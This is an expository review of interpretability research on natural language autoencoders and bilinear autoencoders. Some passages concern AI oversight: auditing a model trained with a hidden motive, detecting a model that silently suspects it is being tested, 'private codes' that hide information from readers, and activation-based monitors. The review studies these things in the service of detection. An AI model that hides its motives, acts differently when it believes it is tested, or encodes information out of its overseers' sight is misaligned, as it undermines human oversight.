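Training was unstable when it started from two plain copies of the model. A language model has never been given one of its later-layer activations in place of a word, so the verbalizer wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a warm start based on summaries. They cut off texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to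 produce the activations from the lists. After this stage, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance.

In the main stage, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because no gradient passes through a choice of words. In the version for open models, it writes several texts for the same activation. Texts with smaller reconstruction errors get higher rewards, and training makes them more likely. The share of variance explained rose by about the same amount with each doubling of training steps, and reached 60 to 80 per cent in the final NLAs.

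### What keeps the text readable

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the loss doesn't require the text to be readable, or even related to the activation's content. The reason is the same as for the matrix $G$ in a linear autoencoder. If the verbalizer wrote "mouse" for every activation about a rabbit and "rabbit" for every activation about a mouse, and the reconstructor swapped them back, the reconstructions would be just as good, but the text would be fluent but wrong.

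In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the variance explained kept rising, so training for reconstruction alone did not keep the words tied to their usual meanings.

The warm start and a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty keep the text readable. The penalty grows as the verbalizer's next-word probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. Swapping rabbits and mice would incur a large penalty, because the warm-started verbalizer would seldom write "mouse" for an activation about a rabbit. The penalty probably does less to prevent swaps between words that had similar probabilities after the warm start.

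The loss has no sparsity term, but the text is arguably a sparse description anyway. The warm-start summaries listed only four or five features, and the verbalizer kept imitating this format, so the text mentions only a handful of the many thousands of concepts it could have mentioned.

### What the texts reveal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the texts in five settings where they could predict what an activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though some gains were small. On a classification task, for example, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 83 to 86 per cent. A language model that read the original input would probably do well on all five tests. The higher scores therefore show progress during training, but they don't show that the texts reveal anything a reader couldn't get from the input.

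Another test was to edit a text and see whether the model's behaviour changed accordingly. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's text for the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and reconstructed an activation from each version. They then added the difference, $\Delta = g(z_{\text{edited}}) - g(z)$, to the model's activation at the line break:

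$$x \;\rightarrow\; x + \alpha\,\|x\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|} .$$

With a large enough strength $\alpha$, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But only about half of the attempts succeeded, and some produced odd lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. The reconstruction may have lost something the model needed, or the plan may be spread over several tokens or layers.

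In a second experiment, the edit changed only "reward" to "penalty". The user had asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. Steering with the edited text led to more odd answers than steering with a random direction. The edit mentioned no odd number, so it can't have worked just by making a particular word more likely. The model's tendency to give even numbers was fragile, however, and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

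Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a test in which an AI agent had to find the hidden motive of a model trained to misbehave. The agent succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when it used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) without seeing the model's training data, compared with less than 3 per cent when it had no NLA, even with other interpretability tools. SAE latents revealed individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind them.

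This comparison favoured the NLA, because its verbalizer started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its weights already encoded the motive. The SAE was trained only on generic data. Some of what the verbalizer wrote may have come from its own weights rather than from the activation.

### Good reconstructions from false statements

The texts also contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one text named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims were more often correct when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Anthropic advises reading the texts for their themes and checking findings by other methods.

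A claim about the input is easy to check, but a claim about what the model is doing is much harder to test. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction is no evidence for such claims, because a text can identify an activation without describing it correctly. They imagine a text with two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim to recover the activation. If the second were false, the reconstruction would get worse only to the extent that the wrong words shifted it.

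Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims to see which ones the reconstructor used. Deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, which suggests some pressure towards truth. But deleting false claims related to the passage also increased the error more than deleting unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the right subject, and that true claims help most because they are usually the closest. All the deleted claims were about the input, so the experiment doesn't cover claims about the model's reasoning.

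The same problem affects the NLA's most prominent use, detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The texts indicated such suspicion on 26 per cent of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to make these indications less frequent. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation that encoded only artificial formatting would change in the same way. The experiments show that the texts reflect some difference between tests and real use, but not that the model believes it is being tested.

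### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much the reconstruction depends on each claim. The test used a publicly available NLA for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B and changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, to false alternatives. Only about 2 per cent of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. This is a lower bound, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time.

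Paraphrasing the texts hardly affected the reconstructions, but masking the content words ruined them. The general subject therefore accounts for most of the score, and the verbalizer can get many details wrong without lowering it much. Many of these details were probably not in the activation, since probes recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the general subject.

Something like the swap of rabbit and mouse happened in small artificial settings where Dingeto knew exactly what each activation represented. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed "private codes", false words that the reconstruction depended on. To confirm this, Dingeto gave the texts to a separately trained reconstructor. For the parts of the text that carried a private code, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23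 per cent, while true claims kept their effect.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden messages in their own NLAs by paraphrasing the texts, reordering them and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse. These tests would expose a message hidden in word order or punctuation, but they would probably miss a private code, because a paraphrase keeps the subject of the text, such as a mouse. A separately trained reconstructor is a better check. It is unclear whether large NLAs develop private codes. Dingeto attributes the errors of the Qwen NLA mainly to missing information.

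Dingeto's remedy trains the language model itself so that a simple probe can read chosen content from its activations. In the artificial settings, new verbalizers then stated this content correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. In the small language model Pythia-160M, new verbalizers stated it correctly just under half the time, up from almost never. But someone has to choose the content in advance, which removes a major attraction of NLAs.

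### Better reconstructions, less useful texts

Longer training should make the texts more useful if reconstruction is a good guide to readability. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested this with NLAs for Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. Mossing works at Anthropic and co-wrote the original NLA paper, so the study is not an independent replication.

Some of their results are encouraging. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, it answered more accurately from NLA texts for four to eight activations than from the original writing. The texts thus revealed information that was in the model's activations but missing from its direct answers.

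All the scores rose during the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the texts revealed less about a book's historical period and the method behind an answer to a maths problem, although the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that these facts contribute too little to reconstruction, so training replaces them with others that contribute more. A lesion in a medical scan can disappear from an ordinary autoencoder's code for the same reason.

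They also added a reward for claims that a language model judged to be true. This reward made checkable claims more accurate when used for a final 50 steps, but made the texts vague when used throughout training. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a 2026 study by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, in which NLAs were no more useful than reading the transcript for predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

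NLAs also take a lot of compute. They write about 500 tokens for every activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to use them on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) argued that monitoring activations has become more urgent because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but the interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be its main defence.

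### Latents for curved shapes

Bilinear autoencoders address a different problem, which is that some concepts lie on a manifold rather than along a single direction. A manifold is a shape that looks flat from close up, such as a curve or the surface of a ball. Engels and colleagues found simple examples in the days of the week and the months, which each lie on a circle. An SAE latent measures how far an activation extends along one direction, so it can single out one part of a circle but not the circle as a whole.

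In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, the latents are quadratic, which means that they depend on squares and products of the activation's entries. The simplest is the squared extent along one direction, $(w^\top x)^2$. More generally,

$$z_i = x^\top W_i\, x = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(v_j^\top x)^2 ,$$

where $W_i$ is a symmetric matrix of weights, and the perpendicular directions $v_j$ and the numbers $\lambda_j$ come from that matrix. The number of nonzero $\lambda_j$ is the latent's rank.

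For example, suppose the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 2, centred on zero, in the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$. A latent of rank 2 with $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$ has the value

$$(2\cos\theta)^2 + (2\sin\theta)^2 = 4$$

at every point on the circle. It responds equally to every day and is zero for activations with no component in that plane. The latent could therefore mean "day of the week", but its value would not reveal which day. To find that out, a person would have to look at where the activation lies in the plane, which the latent's weights identify.

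Other quadratic latents do vary around the circle. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = -1$, for example, the value is $4\cos 2\theta$. But no quadratic latent can distinguish opposite points, because the coordinates of $x$ and $-x$ have the same squares and products.

### Where bilinear autoencoders use sparsity

A bilinear autoencoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of entries in an activation $x$, written $X = xx^\top$, instead of $x$. Activations in the smallest model tested have 1,024 entries, which gives 524,800 different products, and the autoencoder had 8,192 latents. The code is therefore larger than the activation (overcomplete) but much smaller than what it has to reconstruct (undercomplete), so the autoencoder can't simply copy its input, even without a sparsity constraint.

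But avoiding copying doesn't fix the axes. If each $W_i$ becomes one row of a large matrix $\mathcal{W}$, the reconstruction is $\mathcal{W}^\top\mathcal{W}X$, with $X$ written as a single column. For any rotation $Q$ of the latents,

$$(Q\mathcal{W})^\top(Q\mathcal{W}) = \mathcal{W}^\top\mathcal{W} .$$

Without further constraints, the latents are as free to rotate as those of a linear autoencoder.

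The paper uses two kinds of sparsity to restrict them. One is a penalty on how widely each latent's activity is spread over the tokens in a batch:

$$\frac{\|z_i - b_i\|_1 \,/\, \|z_i - b_i\|_2 - 1}{\sqrt{n} - 1} .$$

In this formula, $z_i$ lists the values of latent $i$ on all $n$ tokens, and $b_i$ is an adjustable offset. The penalty is 1 if the latent differs from its offset by the same amount on every token and 0 if it differs on only one. In a batch of 8,192 tokens, a latent that differs from its offset by the same amount on 1 per cent of tokens and equals it on the rest gets a penalty of 0.09. Unlike TopK, the penalty doesn't limit how many latents are active on the same token.

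The other kind of sparsity is in the weights. In the main version, called composite, each latent is a mixture of simpler quadratic terms, and only 0.1 per cent of the possible mixing weights can be nonzero, an average of about 16 terms per latent. The paper also tests an "atomic" version, with one term per latent, and a "quadratic" version, with no limit on mixing.

According to the paper, squared latents are also sparse by nature. It proves that for random inputs, $(w^\top x)^2$ exceeds a given threshold far less often than $w^\top x$ does. However, this difference comes from comparing unequal thresholds. A squared latent exceeds 0.5 only if $|w^\top x|$ exceeds 0.71, and an ordinary latent with a threshold of 0.71 would be active even less often, because it responds to only one sign.

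### Evidence for curved structure

On every second layer of a Qwen 3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters, the quadratic version had the lowest reconstruction error, followed by the composite and atomic versions. After a correction for the different targets, bilinear autoencoders also outperformed a TopK SAE with 32 active latents in most comparisons. This suggests that combinations of directions capture structure that single directions miss. But the comparison didn't control for the number of active latents, and lower error doesn't make the latents more readable.

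The paper also measured how many dimensions each latent uses. Five dimensions were enough to capture most composite latents well, while most latents in the quadratic version used nearly all the dimensions available. Sparse mixing weights therefore made the shapes simple enough to inspect, which allowing curved shapes did not do by itself.

Individual latents were not very stable. When the researchers varied the strength of the activity penalty, matched latents agreed by only 15 to 50 per cent, but the spaces the latents covered agreed by more than 90 per cent for similar penalties. As in linear autoencoders, training determined the space more reliably than the axes within it.

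To interpret the latents, the researchers plotted activations along each latent's three strongest directions. One latent responded to references to the United States, with separate clusters for the tokens in "U.S.". In another, uses of the word "drug" fell between coffee, smoking and alcohol. The researchers hand-picked these examples and did not evaluate the short labels that Claude wrote for the most important latents. The paper reports no interpretability scores and leaves interventions to future work.

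The paper notes that a latent of rank 2 could capture a circle, but it doesn't report finding the circle of weekdays or months. A latent that captured the weekday circle would respond to every point on it, including those between the days, so it wouldn't show whether the model represents the days as a continuum or, as Gupta and colleagues concluded for a Llama model, as seven separate states.
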